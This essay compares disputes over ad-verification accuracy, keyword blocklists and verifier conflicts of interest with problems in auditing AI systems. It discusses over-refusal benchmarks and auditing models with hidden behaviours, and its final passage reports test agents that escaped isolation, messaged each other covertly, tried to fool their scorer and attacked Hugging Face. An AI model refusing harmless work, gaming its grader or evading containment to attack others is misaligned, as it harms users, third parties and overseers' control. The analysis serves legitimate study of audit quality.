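The Media Rating Council (MRC) had never before commented publicly on an Adalytics report. George Ivie, its chief executive, told MediaPost that it commented on this one because some of the conclusions touched on its own standards. The council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) says that Adalytics left out the sections of the standard that deal with filtering before purchase. Accredited firms must check every impression after the ad is served and remove known bots. Filtering earlier is optional, and the council advises caution, partly because refusals can reveal a verifier's methods to bot operators. Early filtering also keeps the bots out of later reports, so advertisers can't see which sites attract them. The companies that buy and sell the ad slot decide whether an ad runs, and they can ignore a verifier's warning.

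The council is the authority on how the industry is supposed to filter traffic, since it wrote the rules. It said much less about how well the filters had worked in these cases. It had not tested each of Adalytics' examples, and billing is outside its remit. Its audits check that firms apply the industry's lists to live traffic after ads are served. The audits had never covered IAS's pre-purchase filter or the publisher tool behind the 17% and 77% figures, so the council's analysis neither confirms nor refutes those figures. The council says that no service it accredits for detecting invalid traffic uses sampling, but this does not settle what the former IAS employee said, because the publisher tool was not accredited.

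The council was not neutral either, because it had accredited the firms that Adalytics was criticizing. Still, the council considers it "very likely" that a material amount of sophisticated invalid traffic goes undetected, and it planned to add some of Adalytics' observations to its own tests. It also encouraged the verifiers to show their clients, and perhaps the public, how they had classified each example.

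### What selected examples can show

Both sides accept that ads reached the bots, that HTTP Archive's crawler identifies itself as a bot, and that an ad can still run after a vendor correctly flags a bot. Adalytics itself cautions that code on a page cannot show who was at fault. The two sides disagree about whether advertisers paid for the ads served to bots, whether filtering before purchase is worth its price, and how often verifiers make mistakes. MediaPost's *he said she said bot said* suggested that everyone might technically be right about billing, since an impression can appear in a log but be removed before the invoice.

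The 2024 examples are not enough to calculate how often verifiers make mistakes, because Adalytics collected only pages on which an ad was visible and so left out those where a filter had blocked the ad. If a researcher found 500 ads on unsafe pages that a filter should have stopped, the filter's miss rate would be 50% if it had judged 1,000 unsafe impressions in all, but 0.05% if it had judged a million. The examples are enough to disprove a promise of perfection, however, and AdExchanger reports that both verifiers boasted of 100% suitable placements in their marketing.

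The 17% and 77% figures from 2025 are real rates, because Adalytics chose the visits by who sent them, not by how IAS labeled them. They apply only to harmless crawlers visiting sites that used one IAS tool, and the rates for criminals' bots might be higher or lower. The sample also can't be used to measure false alarms, because it contains no people, so a tool that labeled every visitor a bot would get a perfect score.

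A shared sample could have settled most of the dispute. The parties might have drawn 10,000 purchased impressions at random, had people review the pages, and added visits from known bots and paid volunteers. Each verifier would have handed over its labels before seeing the answers, and the advertisers would have supplied the matching invoices. But nobody combined Adalytics' bot records, the verifiers' labels and the advertisers' invoices.

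### The wrong score for X

DoubleVerify has admitted to one large error, which made X look less safe for advertisers than it had measured. From October 24, 2023 to March 14, 2024, a summary chart on its customer dashboard showed X's brand suitability rate in place of its brand safety rate. A strict advertiser can give a platform a low suitability rate even if nothing on it is unsafe by common standards. X's safety rate appeared to be as low as 70% in some cases, while platforms aim for 99%. In a letter to customers quoted in Fox Business' *X platform's brand safety score for advertisers hurt by error*, DoubleVerify put the correct rate above 99.99% across all the campaigns it measured. It apologized, corrected the past figures and began a review of its systems.

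X said the error had a "significant impact" on its business. This is plausible, since the companies with access to the data included Amazon, Disney and Sony, but nobody has separated the error's effect from other causes. Some advertisers had already left X, and Elon Musk's public remarks about them may have put off others.

The correct rate was available elsewhere on the same dashboard throughout the four and a half months. Even so, it was X's own engineers who noticed the mistake, according to BNN Bloomberg's *DoubleVerify apologizes for misrepresenting X's brand safety rating* (2024). X had a strong reason to look, because it was losing customers over the wrong score. If the chart had made X look too safe, it would have lacked that reason, and the error might have lasted much longer.

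The correction did not settle whether the corrected rate was accurate. MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Confirms Misrepresentation Of X's Brand Safety Measurement* said the rate might be surprising, given X's cuts to its moderation staff and the pro-Nazi content on the platform. A rate above 99.99% means DoubleVerify flagged fewer than one in 10,000 of the impressions it measured, and that count excludes any unsafe posts its classifier missed.

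### Testing the AI auditors

An argument over an AI audit could easily go the same way. Suppose an auditor reports that a developer's safeguards work, and a critic then publishes 20 harmful answers from the model. The developer replies that the critic tested a customer's version of the model with some of the safeguards turned off. The auditor says it found the same weakness and described it in the confidential part of its report. An outsider could not tell whether the audit had failed, and the 20 answers would not show how often the safeguards fail.

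Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent checks on audit quality, with public reports at least every quarter. The reviewers would look at whether an audit report names the evaluator, states the limits on its access, and gives enough detail for someone with similar access to repeat the work. They would also measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. A future oversight body could go further and have a second auditor redo an audit with equivalent access. For this, the first auditor would need to record its procedures and evidence, and preferably write down its questions and pass marks before seeing any results.

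Data on how often auditors agree would be useful, but high agreement would not by itself show that their audits are accurate. Two auditors who each approved 95% of a developer's claims at random would agree on about 90.5% of them, with both approving 90.25% and both rejecting 0.25%. Competent auditors can also agree because they use the same tools and miss the same things. A re-test therefore needs some cases where the answer is known in advance, as it was in Dhar's experiment.

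Researchers have started to build such cases. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing techniques on language models with hidden behaviors, so the testers know what there is to find. Under some of its scoring instructions, the grader judges whether a model reveals awareness of its hidden behavior before anyone has demonstrated it, and gives the lower score when in doubt.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents, describes a similar test that a provider of verification infrastructure ran on its own instrument. The provider made 2,940 evaluations across 60 cases with four types of fault, and determined how small a fault of each type the instrument could detect. It also ran the instrument on 60 clean records and got no false alarms. An outsider can repeat a sample of the checks with one command. The clean records provide a measure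 of false alarms, which the 2025 bot data lacked, but 60 is a small sample. An instrument with a true false alarm rate of 5% would still produce no false alarms on 60 records about one time in twenty, and an auditor with that rate would wrongly reject 50 of every 1,000 sound claims.

According to the protocol, this was not a test of AI audits. The faults did not include prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack an AI agent. The test also produced no estimate of the "beta factor", an engineering term for the share of failures that affect supposedly independent safeguards together. For audits, the beta factor would measure how much a second auditor adds, but nobody has estimated it yet.

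The number of planted faults matters as much as their realism. An auditor that finds 18 out of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%, so a ranking of auditors based on such a test would mostly reflect luck. Faults are also harder to plant in a company than in a model. To test an organizational audit, someone might have to create realistic company records showing, for example, that the safety test was run on a different version of the model from the one released. An auditor that finds planted faults may still miss those a company has deliberately hidden, just as a tool that detects HTTP Archive's crawler may miss a criminal's bot.

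Both auditors would have to examine the same frozen version of the model, with the same safeguards and the same access. Neither the auditors nor the developer should have the test answers. Brundage and colleagues add that companies should promise not to look at, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent, and that auditors could include marker text in the material to detect later whether a model was trained on it.

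The auditors would also need to answer the same question, which is far from certain at present. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing whole AI systems, counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 different qualities. Over half of the documents did not specify who would do the auditing, and about two-thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals. If two auditors used different approaches and reached different verdicts, the re-test would not show which of them had made a mistake.

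Someone also has to decide which audits to repeat. Repeating audits only when someone complains would select the ones developers dislike, much as X found the error that hurt it. Choosing audits at random would also catch mistakes that make a developer look safer than it is, which the developer has little reason to report.

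## Keyword blocking and the cost of false alarms

Adalytics and the verifiers argued mostly about ads that a filter should have stopped. News publishers complain about false alarms, which keep ads off pages that would not have harmed the advertiser. Keyword blocklists are the crudest source of these false alarms.

### How the lists work and why they grow

Blocklist software searches a page's text or address for listed words and ignores their context. CHEQ's *The Economic Cost of Keyword Blacklists for Online Publishers* (2019) collects examples. Standard lists kept ads off an article on the first image of a black hole because it described a "violent" jet of energy, and off a guide to Disney's streaming service because it mentioned *Attack of the Clones*. Some lists also match parts of words. The magazine publisher Hearst said that articles about Meghan Markle regularly lost ads because her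 title, Duchess of Sussex, contains "sex".

The advertiser or its agency usually decides which words to block, sometimes starting from a standard industry list, and the verifier provides the tool. Publishers said that some lists had reached 3,000 words by 2019. Advertisers and agencies add a few more after each disaster and tend not to remove them. Hearst's British magazines were still losing ads over the word "Manchester" two years after the Manchester Arena bombing. In AdExchanger's *Keyword Blocking Demonetized More Than Half Of Reuters’ Brand-Safe Stories*, Phil Andraos of Reuters says that brands blocked "Paris" after the Notre-Dame fire of 2019 and were still blocking it when Reuters covered the 2024 Olympics. In Digiday's *‘Time to put their money where their mouth is’*, a British news publisher says that "black", "LGBTQ" and "Muslim" often appear on lists because someone added them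 five years earlier.

A major news story can trigger many of these lists at once. Adalytics' *Tens of thousands of news articles are labeled as unsafe for advertisers* cites BuzzFeed's reporting on one brand that used IAS. In January 2020, IAS blocked 3% of the ads the brand tried to place on the *New York Times* website. In March, it blocked about 36%, partly because of words related to Covid-19.

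Publishers lose the money, but they cannot edit the keyword lists and often cannot see them. Kelly Facer of Sightline Media, which publishes military news, told CHEQ that working out why a campaign had stalled was "just a guessing game" until someone chose to tell her. Some smaller publishers reportedly reword their articles to get past the lists.

### The $2.8 billion estimate

The most quoted estimate of the damage, from the same CHEQ report, is that wrongful keyword blocking cost US news publishers $2.8 billion in 2019. CHEQ is a verifier that sells an AI classifier as a replacement for keyword lists. It commissioned the study, carried it out with the University of Baltimore's business school, and based it partly on its own data.

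The calculation starts from $12 billion a year of online advertising on US news sites, including $6.6 billion for consumer magazines. CHEQ estimates that keyword lists apply to 80% of the ads, that 40% of the content is safe, and that the lists wrongly block 57% of the safe articles. Multiplying these figures gives a loss of about $2.2 billion. Leaving out the 80% gives $2.7 billion, and doing the same for Japan gives the $98 million that CHEQ reports. The published totals therefore probably omit the 80% step, which the report says they include.

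A bigger problem is that the method treats a blocked article as one that earns nothing. In practice, when one advertiser's list rules out a page, another advertiser usually buys the slot for less, and the publisher loses only the difference. The inputs are hard to believe, too. If the lists also caught every unsafe page, they would block about 83% of news content. Yet the report quotes an executive at Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, as saying that a standard list blocks up to 20% of its site. Business news is probably safer than most, but the gap is very large.

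CHEQ's revised edition of the report (2020) adds a loss of $1.3 billion from blocked coronavirus stories between February and June that year. This figure is even less reliable because it counts every blocked story as a loss, although CHEQ judged only about 60% of them safe for most advertisers.

Later articles repeat the $2.8 billion estimate without its original source. *Stagwell CEO* (Penn, 2025), published in *Fortune*, gives no source for it. AdExchanger's article on Reuters credits it to Stagwell, the marketing group Mark Penn runs, which campaigns for more advertising in news. Publishers surely lose some money to bad blocklists, but the estimate is too weak to show how much.

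Another widely repeated figure is that blocklists stop ads on 73% of safe LGBTQ news because of words such as "lesbian" and "same sex". CHEQ's report applies the figure to LGBTQ news in general, but Digiday, which also credits CHEQ, gives it for a single site, PinkNews. The explanation is plausible, since a site for gay readers can hardly avoid these words, but the 73% may describe only one publisher.

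### The Reuters test

IAS and Reuters have produced better evidence. IAS took Reuters pages that its own classifier had rated low or medium risk and checked how many would trigger a typical keyword blocklist. The share was 54% in the news section and 4.27% in the lifestyle section. The lifestyle pages that would have triggered it included an article about the filming of *The Devil Wears Prada 2* whose web address contained the word "shot".

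The test used no live campaigns, so it shows only what a typical list would do. The share of pages affected may also differ from the share of revenue. In the lifestyle section, the pages at risk accounted for 13.5% of ad impressions, about three times their share of pages, so popular articles may be more exposed than the page counts suggest. The test also assumes that IAS's classifier is correct. Some advertisers would avoid a medium-risk page anyway, and IAS wants customers to replace their keyword lists with the classifier.

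IAS also told AdExchanger that keywords alone block only 0.25% of impressions on its platform. This is compatible with the 54% because the smaller figure covers every kind of site and every client, including those that use no list, and excludes pages that another filter would also have blocked. Andraos, however, said that most advertisers seem to use extensive lists. The two companies see different parts of the market, and neither has published how much less a news page earns because of the lists, a figure that would settle the matter.

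### Classifiers that disagree

Replacing the lists with classifiers would stop the software from confusing a film shoot with a shooting, but it is less clear whether it would get rid of most false alarms. For *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, a 2026 conference study, Smith, Grossman and colleagues collected the ratings that DoubleVerify, IAS and Oracle gave to 3,219 articles on 51 popular news sites. Of these articles, 44% had been rated unsafe by at least one verifier. The share was 52% on general news sites and 33% on sites devoted to a subject such as business.

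The 44% is a broad measure. IAS does not usually give an overall verdict, so the researchers counted an article as unsafe if IAS had flagged it in any category, including politics and pop culture. An advertiser that avoids only a few subjects would block far fewer articles. The sample also covers only publishers that load the verifiers' ratings into their own pages.

The verifiers disagreed on 23% of the 583 articles that exactly two of them had rated, and on 42% of the 89 articles, all from *Forbes*, that all three had rated. To account for chance agreement, the researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The usual standard is at least 0.8, with 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Alpha was 0.42 for IAS and Oracle, 0.53 for Oracle and DoubleVerify, and only 0.19 for IAS and DoubleVerify.

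Different standards explain part of this, because IAS uses 29 categories and Oracle 10. But even within matching categories, when at least one verifier had flagged an article, the two disagreed about 63% of the time. In 2021, Adalytics had similarly found that Oracle's tool Moat and a rival tool from Comscore agreed on only 58.7% of 25,730 *Wall Street Journal* articles.

Smith and colleagues had no set of correct answers, so they could not measure how often each verifier was wrong, but they found some plain mistakes by hand. IAS rated an article about an update for Samsung phones as high risk for drugs. DoubleVerify did not flag death or injury in an article about exploding pagers that reported nine dead and 2,750 injured. Forrester's *The Brand Safety Industry Is [Redacted]* reports that brand safety technology marked *TIME*'s Person of the Year article on Taylor Swift as unsafe because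 it contained the word "feminism", while the same vendors let ads run beside content too disturbing for Forrester to describe. A filter can block harmless pages and still miss harmful ones, so a high block rate is not evidence that it works.

### What hard news does to a brand

Blocking war reporting would make sense if ads beside it did the brand real harm. In *Attention Spillovers from News to Ads*, Simonov, Valletti and Veiga (2024) tested this with 1,013 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant read nine recent newspaper articles, eight of which carried randomly assigned ads for well-known brands. Some of the articles covered the pandemic or the Black Lives Matter protests, subjects that many advertisers were blocking at the time. The participants' own cameras tracked how long they looked at each ad. Afterward, for each brand, they chose between a voucher worth £10 or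 $10 and a smaller amount of cash, and they actually received one of their choices.

People spent less time on the hard news and therefore less time looking at the ads beside it. But each second spent looking at an ad raised recall and purchases 18% to 43% more beside hard news than beside soft news, although this difference could be due to chance. The study found no evidence that ads beside hard news were less effective. It tested only familiar brands beside stories on two subjects in established newspapers, and an unknown brand beside photographs of a massacre might fare worse.

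A much larger survey had similar results but is weaker evidence. Stagwell (2024) had its own research firm question 49,990 American adults. Among the youngest, 65% said they would buy from brands whose ads ran beside articles on the Middle East conflict, compared with 69% for sports articles. Stagwell calls the gap minimal, but four points could matter to an advertiser that can advertise beside sports articles for the same price. People's stated intentions also often differ from what they buy. Stagwell has since launched a marketplace for news advertising, according to MediaPost's *Stagwell Unveils News-Focused Private Marketplace*, so it profits if advertisers believe the survey.

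Findings on ads shown with offensive content conflict. In *Brand safety*, Bellman, Abdelmoety and colleagues (2018) showed 200 people short ads before neutral, violent, sexual and extremist videos. The videos had no effect on attitudes to the brand or memory of the ad. *Brands in Unsafe Places*, which uses Twitter data and six experiments, reports that such placements can erode consumers' trust in a brand. In *Spillover Effects of Brand Safety Violations in Social Media*, people who saw an ad beside offensive posts were more inclined to criticize the brand to others, but only if they found the ad intrusive. Research Live (2018) reports a study by the agency group IPG and CHEQ, which had an interest in stressing the danger. In that study, two-thirds of likely buyers became less likely to buy after seeing a brand's ad beside unsafe content.

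Some of the conflict may come from the timing of the ads, since Bellman and colleagues showed theirs before the video. They also point out that their experiment did not test the harm an advertiser can suffer if its money reaches extremists and a newspaper reports it. This happened to YouTube's advertisers in 2017. The main danger is probably a rare scandal, which an experiment on individual viewers cannot measure. Such a scandal is much more likely to come from an extremist video than from a newspaper article on terrorism, but a keyword list treats the two alike.

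### When blocking pays

Even if a page is almost certainly harmless, blocking it can be a sensible choice for the advertiser. Suppose that a bad placement costs the shoe company H, and that skipping a good page costs it c. If a page has a probability p of being bad, running the ad there has an expected cost of pH. Blocking the page has an expected cost of (1 − p)c, because the company loses something only if the page was good. The company should therefore block when pH is greater than (1 − p)c, which simplifies to:

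p > c / (c + H)

Suppose a newspaper reports one bad placement in a million, which costs the company $1 million, and nobody notices the rest. H then averages $1. If the company had no other page to buy, skipping a good one might cost it a fifth of a cent in lost profit. It should then block any page with more than about a 0.2% chance of being bad.

But the company can usually find a similar reader on another page. If that reader is worth only a hundredth of a cent less, c falls to $0.0001 and the threshold falls to about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. A word then belongs on the blocklist even if 9,998 of every 10,000 pages that contain it are harmless.

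The same numbers explain why nobody removes outdated words from the lists. If an outdated word keeps the company off a million good pages a year, removing it would save $100, which might be less than the cost of the staff time needed to discuss it. The agency employee in charge of the list has even less reason to remove the word, since that person could lose the account over a scandal and nobody will notice a slightly better campaign.

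The formula leaves out the publisher's losses. Suppose the shoe company could buy 100,000 impressions on war reporting, each with a 0.1% chance of being bad. Running the ads would cost it an expected $100, and blocking them costs about $10, so the company blocks them and is about $90 better off. The publisher sells the slots to other advertisers for half a cent less each and loses $500. If the shoe company had to count the publisher's loss as its own, its blocking threshold would rise to about 0.5% and it would run the ads.

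CHEQ fairly calls this a negative externality, a cost that falls on someone who had no say in the decision, even if its $2.8 billion figure is wrong. But the shoe company spends its money on another site, perhaps one about sports, so the $500 is not all lost to the economy. The shift harms the public because war reporting now earns less than sports coverage with the same number of readers. Simonov and colleagues warn that publishers may respond by producing less hard news.

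Advertisers may also overestimate the danger. In EMARKETER's *Why advertisers should rethink avoiding news publishers* (2026), Michael Weaver of Al Jazeera says advertisers are "allergic to the news, oftentimes for the wrong reason". If he is right, experiments like the one by Simonov and colleagues could change their minds. Evidence will not help where advertisers have judged the risk correctly and the cost falls on someone else. There, publishers need some way to pass the cost back, such as a contract that charges for blocked pages. Smith and colleagues propose a right to appeal against wrong labels, which would at least spare publishers the guessing.

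### Over-refusal in AI models

An AI audit that counts only harmful answers creates a similar incentive. The easiest way for a developer to improve its score is to make the model refuse more, and a model that refused every request would score perfectly. Refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful is called over-refusal. The stock example is "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this example and explains that training a model to reject more harmful requests can also make it reject more harmless ones that resemble them.

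Researchers measure over-refusal with sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Researchers using XSTest, an early set of 250 requests, traced many false refusals to models overreacting to particular words, a flaw that keyword lists share. OR-Bench, published in 2025, has 80,000 requests. Models have improved a good deal on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 requests from ten public test sets and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated, meaning they hardly distinguish between the models any more.

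Over-refusal remains common elsewhere. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that take spoken input, Qwen3-Omni wrongly refused 48.8% of the harmless requests and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. The rates changed noticeably with the models' general instructions. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) examines small models for use in criminal law that an organization can run on its own computers. They refuse more when the prompt mentions the legal setting. A study of cybersecurity requests likewise found that stating one's authorization increased refusals. A court clerk who explains why they need an answer may therefore be more likely to be refused.

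The rate also depends on what the tester counts. Many AI products have a separate filter that may block an answer before the model itself can refuse. The door-in-the-face study records these blocks separately from refusals, while *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on 141 biology research prompts, counts them as refusals. The user gets no answer in either case, so an auditor who wants to know how a product works for its users should count both.

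*RefusalBench* warns in its subtitle that the refusal rate misranks models on biological research. A high rate could mean a model is good at spotting dangerous requests, or that it refuses ordinary science. To help tell these apart, the benchmark includes 15 separate prompts with no defensive or medical purpose, which a good model should refuse at least 95% of the time. Each model gets each prompt five times, so to meet that threshold it can fail to refuse at most three times out of 75. This is a useful check, though 15 prompts can cover only a few of the ways to ask for something dangerous.

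Comparing two hypothetical models shows what an audit misses when it ignores false alarms. Suppose users send them a million risky-sounding requests, of which 1,000 are actually harmful.

| Illustrative model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 299,700 of 999,000 (30%) |
| Permissive | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 19,980 of 999,000 (2%) |

An audit based only on the first column would rate the strict model twice as safe as the permissive one. The strict model prevents five more harmful answers but also produces 279,720 more false refusals, or about 56,000 for each additional harmful answer prevented.

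False alarms hurt AI developers more than they hurt advertisers. A user whose harmless question goes unanswered may switch to a competitor, which is probably one reason models have improved on the older tests. But if a law or a large customer relies on an audit that counts only harmful answers, the developer has to weigh annoying users against losing a license or a contract. The auditor loses nothing when a model refuses a harmless question, and would face criticism mainly for missing harmful answers.

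### False alarms worth accepting

The strict model may still be the better one. If a false refusal costs a user $1 in lost time, preventing one harmful answer in this example costs about $56,000. That is far too much to prevent an insulting joke. But if a harmful answer had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, its expected cost would be $1 million, and the strict model would be worth using. As H grows, the blocking threshold approaches zero. Someone who thinks AI could help cause a catastrophe should therefore accept many false alarms about requests that could contribute to one, and an audit should not penalize all false refusals equally.

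This argument is sound but easy to overapply. H should include only the harm that the refusal prevents. If the user can find the same instructions in a textbook or get them from another model, a refusal prevents little, however terrible the result. And c is not always small, because the people who ask detailed questions about viruses include vaccine researchers, and refusals that slow their work can lead to deaths. A researcher may also have no substitute for the model that refused to help, whereas an advertiser that skips one news page can buy space on another.

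The argument also applies only to dangers of that size. It justifies a strict filter for questions about making a pathogen more infectious, but not refusing a court clerk's question about a burglary. A single score for the whole model hides this difference. An auditor could instead report both error rates for each type of risk, using harmless requests from people who work in the field. A regulator and a hospital could then apply their own estimates of H and c, and might reasonably disagree about which model is better.

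## Who pays the checkers and who owns them

Publishers lose money when a verifier wrongly blocks a news article, and advertisers complain when it misses a racist page. DoubleVerify gets about nine-tenths of its revenue from advertisers, so it probably worries more about missed pages than about wrongly blocked articles. *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes* (Rijo, 2026) gives the figures for the third quarter of 2026, when revenue reached $205.6 million, up 9% from a year earlier.

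| What DoubleVerify sells | Who pays | Revenue | Share | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for judging ad slots before purchase | Advertisers | $117.6 million | 57% | 10% |
| Measurement of ads bought directly from publishers, social platforms and streaming services | Advertisers | $69.1 million | 34% | 8% |
| Tools for checking one's own ad slots | Platforms and publishers | $18.9 million | 9% | 5% |

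DoubleVerify makes most of its money from filters that help advertisers choose which ads to buy. When it then reports on those ads, it is also reporting on how well its own filters worked.

### A fee for every thousand ads

DoubleVerify charges most advertisers a fixed fee per thousand impressions. Its *DV 2025 Annual Report* counts 9.5 trillion billable transactions in 2025. Judging by the company's revenue that year, the average fee was about seven cents per thousand, or roughly 1% of what advertisers in the ANA's benchmark paid for the ads themselves.

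The verifier charges the same fee whether it finds a bot or a person, so a clean result earns it nothing extra. But it earns more when its clients buy more ads. Suppose the shoe company runs 100 million ads a year and pays $7,000 for the checks. If the verifier's report persuades the company to stop buying the worst fifth of those ads, the verifier loses $1,400 a year. This gives it a weak incentive to overlook bad ads, because the company will probably spend the money on other ads, which the verifier will also check.

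The fee was 2% lower in the third quarter than a year earlier and 4% lower over the first nine months, while the number of ads measured grew 11% in both periods. A competitor, FouAnalytics, now offers unlimited checks for a flat $2 million a year. This removes the verifier's financial incentive to measure more ads, but it is cheaper than paying seven cents per thousand impressions only for advertisers that buy more than about 29 billion impressions a year.

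Discounts or growth in cheaper products could explain the fall. Advertisers can compare prices in minutes but have no good way to compare accuracy, so verifiers may well compete mainly on price. Lower fees don't necessarily mean worse checks, because running a classifier on one more page costs very little and a verifier can cut its fee without cutting any work. But if its basic service gets cheaper every year, a verifier needs other products to sell.

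### Selling the tool and the grade

DoubleVerify has moved into software that helps advertisers buy ads more effectively. According to AdExchanger's *Nielsen Is Acquiring DoubleVerify For $2.15 Billion*, DoubleVerify paid about $125 million in 2023 for Scibids, which uses AI to optimize ad buying, and $85 million in 2025 for Rockerbox, which estimates how much different ads contributed to sales. DoubleVerify credits Scibids with part of its growth in the third quarter of 2026.

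The shoe company can now pay DoubleVerify to guide its bids, screen the pages, grade the ads that ran and estimate the sales they produced. If the grade is poor, the shoe company may ask why it paid for help with bidding. DoubleVerify therefore gains when the grade makes its other products look good, even if the staff who do the grading are scrupulous.

For example, according to VectorShift's automated summary of a 2025 earnings call, a new DoubleVerify tool for buying YouTube ads cut the price per thousand impressions by 24% to 34% in early tests with makers of packaged goods. Impressions rose by 26% to 50%, while brand suitability held steady or improved. The extra impressions mostly follow from the lower price, since at a 34% lower price the same budget buys about 50% more. An advertiser would want someone other than the tool's seller to check the remaining claim, about suitability.

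There is a good argument for selling ad verification and ad-buying software together, because a verifier sees where a vast number of ads go wrong and the software can use that knowledge. But an advertiser can get most of the benefit and avoid most of the conflict of interest by buying the software from one company and verification from another. The same advice applies to an AI company considering buying both evaluations and monitoring tools from Apollo Research.

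### When the buyer pays

Advertisers mostly pay for ad verification, and they lose money when their ads run in front of bots, so they ought to want accurate results. This differs from the arrangement that usually worries people about auditors, in which the company under examination pays the auditor.

Research on credit ratings offers some support for this. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies that issued the debt paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as one would expect if fees from issuers biased its ratings.

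But people within an advertiser have different interests. The finance director wants to know what the ads were worth. The marketing manager approved the media plan, may have picked the verifier, and has to explain the results. Suppose a lenient verifier would report that 2% of the shoe company's ads ran in front of bots, and a strict one would report 12%. Even if the strict verifier is right, the manager may prefer the lenient one, because a figure of 12% would lead to awkward questions about this year's budget and last year's. The agency that placed the ads may also prefer the lenient verifier, because it wants its contract renewed.

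Some managers will still want the strict verifier. Proof of bad traffic can support a refund claim, and a scandal like the one in 2017 would hurt a manager's career more than a bad number in a quarterly report. So having the buyer pay probably reduces the conflict of interest, but it also moves part of the remaining conflict into the buyer's own company, where outsiders are less likely to notice it.

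The evidence that staff and agencies prefer clean reports is only indirect. In the ANA's research, many advertisers did not track how many sites their ads ran on. This is consistent with that preference, but busy people with weak contracts would behave the same way. DoubleVerify says it kept more than 95% of its revenue from existing customers in 2025, but clients might stay either because its reports are accurate or because they are flattering.

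Bad ad purchases can still produce a clean report, as a July 2026 analysis by the ANA, Fiducia and TAG (an industry group that fights ad fraud) shows. *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost* (Rijo, 2026) reports the analysis's finding that only 0.05% of traffic on AI-generated ad inventory was invalid, against 0.32% on clean inventory, and that 77.2% of the ads were viewable, against 74.9%. The AI-generated inventory also cost more, at $7.08 per thousand impressions against $6.15. A manager whose bonus depended on low fraud and high viewability would therefore do better by paying 15% more for pages that a machine had written to attract ads. The figures don't show whether managers know what they are buying.

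Verifiers could supply better evidence from their own records. If clients who receive unfavorable reports are more likely to leave, even when a later review confirms the reports, the theory is right. The simplest remedy is for the finance director to choose the verifier and receive the report directly.

Sellers also pay for checks, beyond the 9% of DoubleVerify's revenue that comes from platforms and publishers. In September 2026 the ad exchange BidSwitch announced that the selling platforms connected to it could get free analysis of their ad slots from Adalytics. BidSwitch reviews the findings before the sellers receive recommendations, and it earns money from the trade in those slots. The companies disclosed no financial terms. Adalytics became known for criticizing the ad industry from outside, and the partnership gives Adalytics a reason to be gentler with at least one exchange.

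### New owners

An advertiser that distrusts its verifier has fewer alternatives than it had a few years ago. Oracle, which owned Moat, closed its advertising business in September 2024. The private equity firm Novacap later took IAS private for $1.9 billion. Less than a year after that deal, Nielsen, the audience measurement company, agreed to buy DoubleVerify for about $2.15 billion. *Nielsen completes acquisition of ad verification firm DoubleVerify* (afaqs!, 2026) reported on December 3 that the sale was complete.

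Novacap is the less troubling owner. AdExchanger points out that under a private equity owner, IAS has no stake in the buying and selling of ads, so it can still credibly call itself independent. Novacap will want to sell IAS for more than it paid, which could push IAS to cut costs or sell more optimization tools, but IAS's public shareholders wanted higher profits too.

Nielsen has closer ties to the companies that DoubleVerify checks. Its audience figures are used to price much of the television advertising in the United States, and television companies also sell ads on streaming services, where DoubleVerify measures quality. A television company that disliked a DoubleVerify report could now complain while negotiating with Nielsen over ratings. There is no sign that this has happened, but the deal is only days old. According to afaqs!, DoubleVerify will keep its name and operate independently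 of Nielsen's other businesses. But it will also draw on the companies' combined capabilities for planning, measurement and AI-enabled optimization, and the two businesses will be harder to keep separate as they share more.

Nielsen has also made measurement errors. The Media Rating Council withdrew accreditation from Nielsen's national and local television ratings in 2021, after the company undercounted audiences during the pandemic. Television networks believe the undercount cost them hundreds of millions of dollars in ad revenue. Nielsen regained accreditation for its national ratings in 2023, but not for its local ones.

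The sale may also make it harder to see who pays DoubleVerify, a problem that has had less attention. As a listed company, DoubleVerify published how much of its revenue came from advertisers and how much from platforms and publishers. According to Rijo, it will stop publishing its accounts now that it is private. If the share from platforms and publishers rose from 9% to 30%, its clients might never find out. They could ask for the figure in their contracts, and the larger ones should.

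AdExchanger sees an advantage in private ownership because verification is basic infrastructure that grows slowly, and investors in public companies dislike slow growth. DoubleVerify's revenue rose only 3% in the second quarter of 2026. An owner content with slow growth would have less reason to push DoubleVerify into optimization. Nielsen may not be that owner, however, because it is making its own case for AI in planning and optimization.

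### OpenAI's free credits for METR

In AI auditing, the company being audited often supplies the money, the access or both. Brundage and colleagues say that AI assessment organizations generally get their funding from a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers. An evaluator that takes no fee still needs the developer's goodwill to examine the next model. METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face shows how this works in practice, largely because METR was unusually open about it.

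In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and the attack grew out of their attempts to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI to write METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

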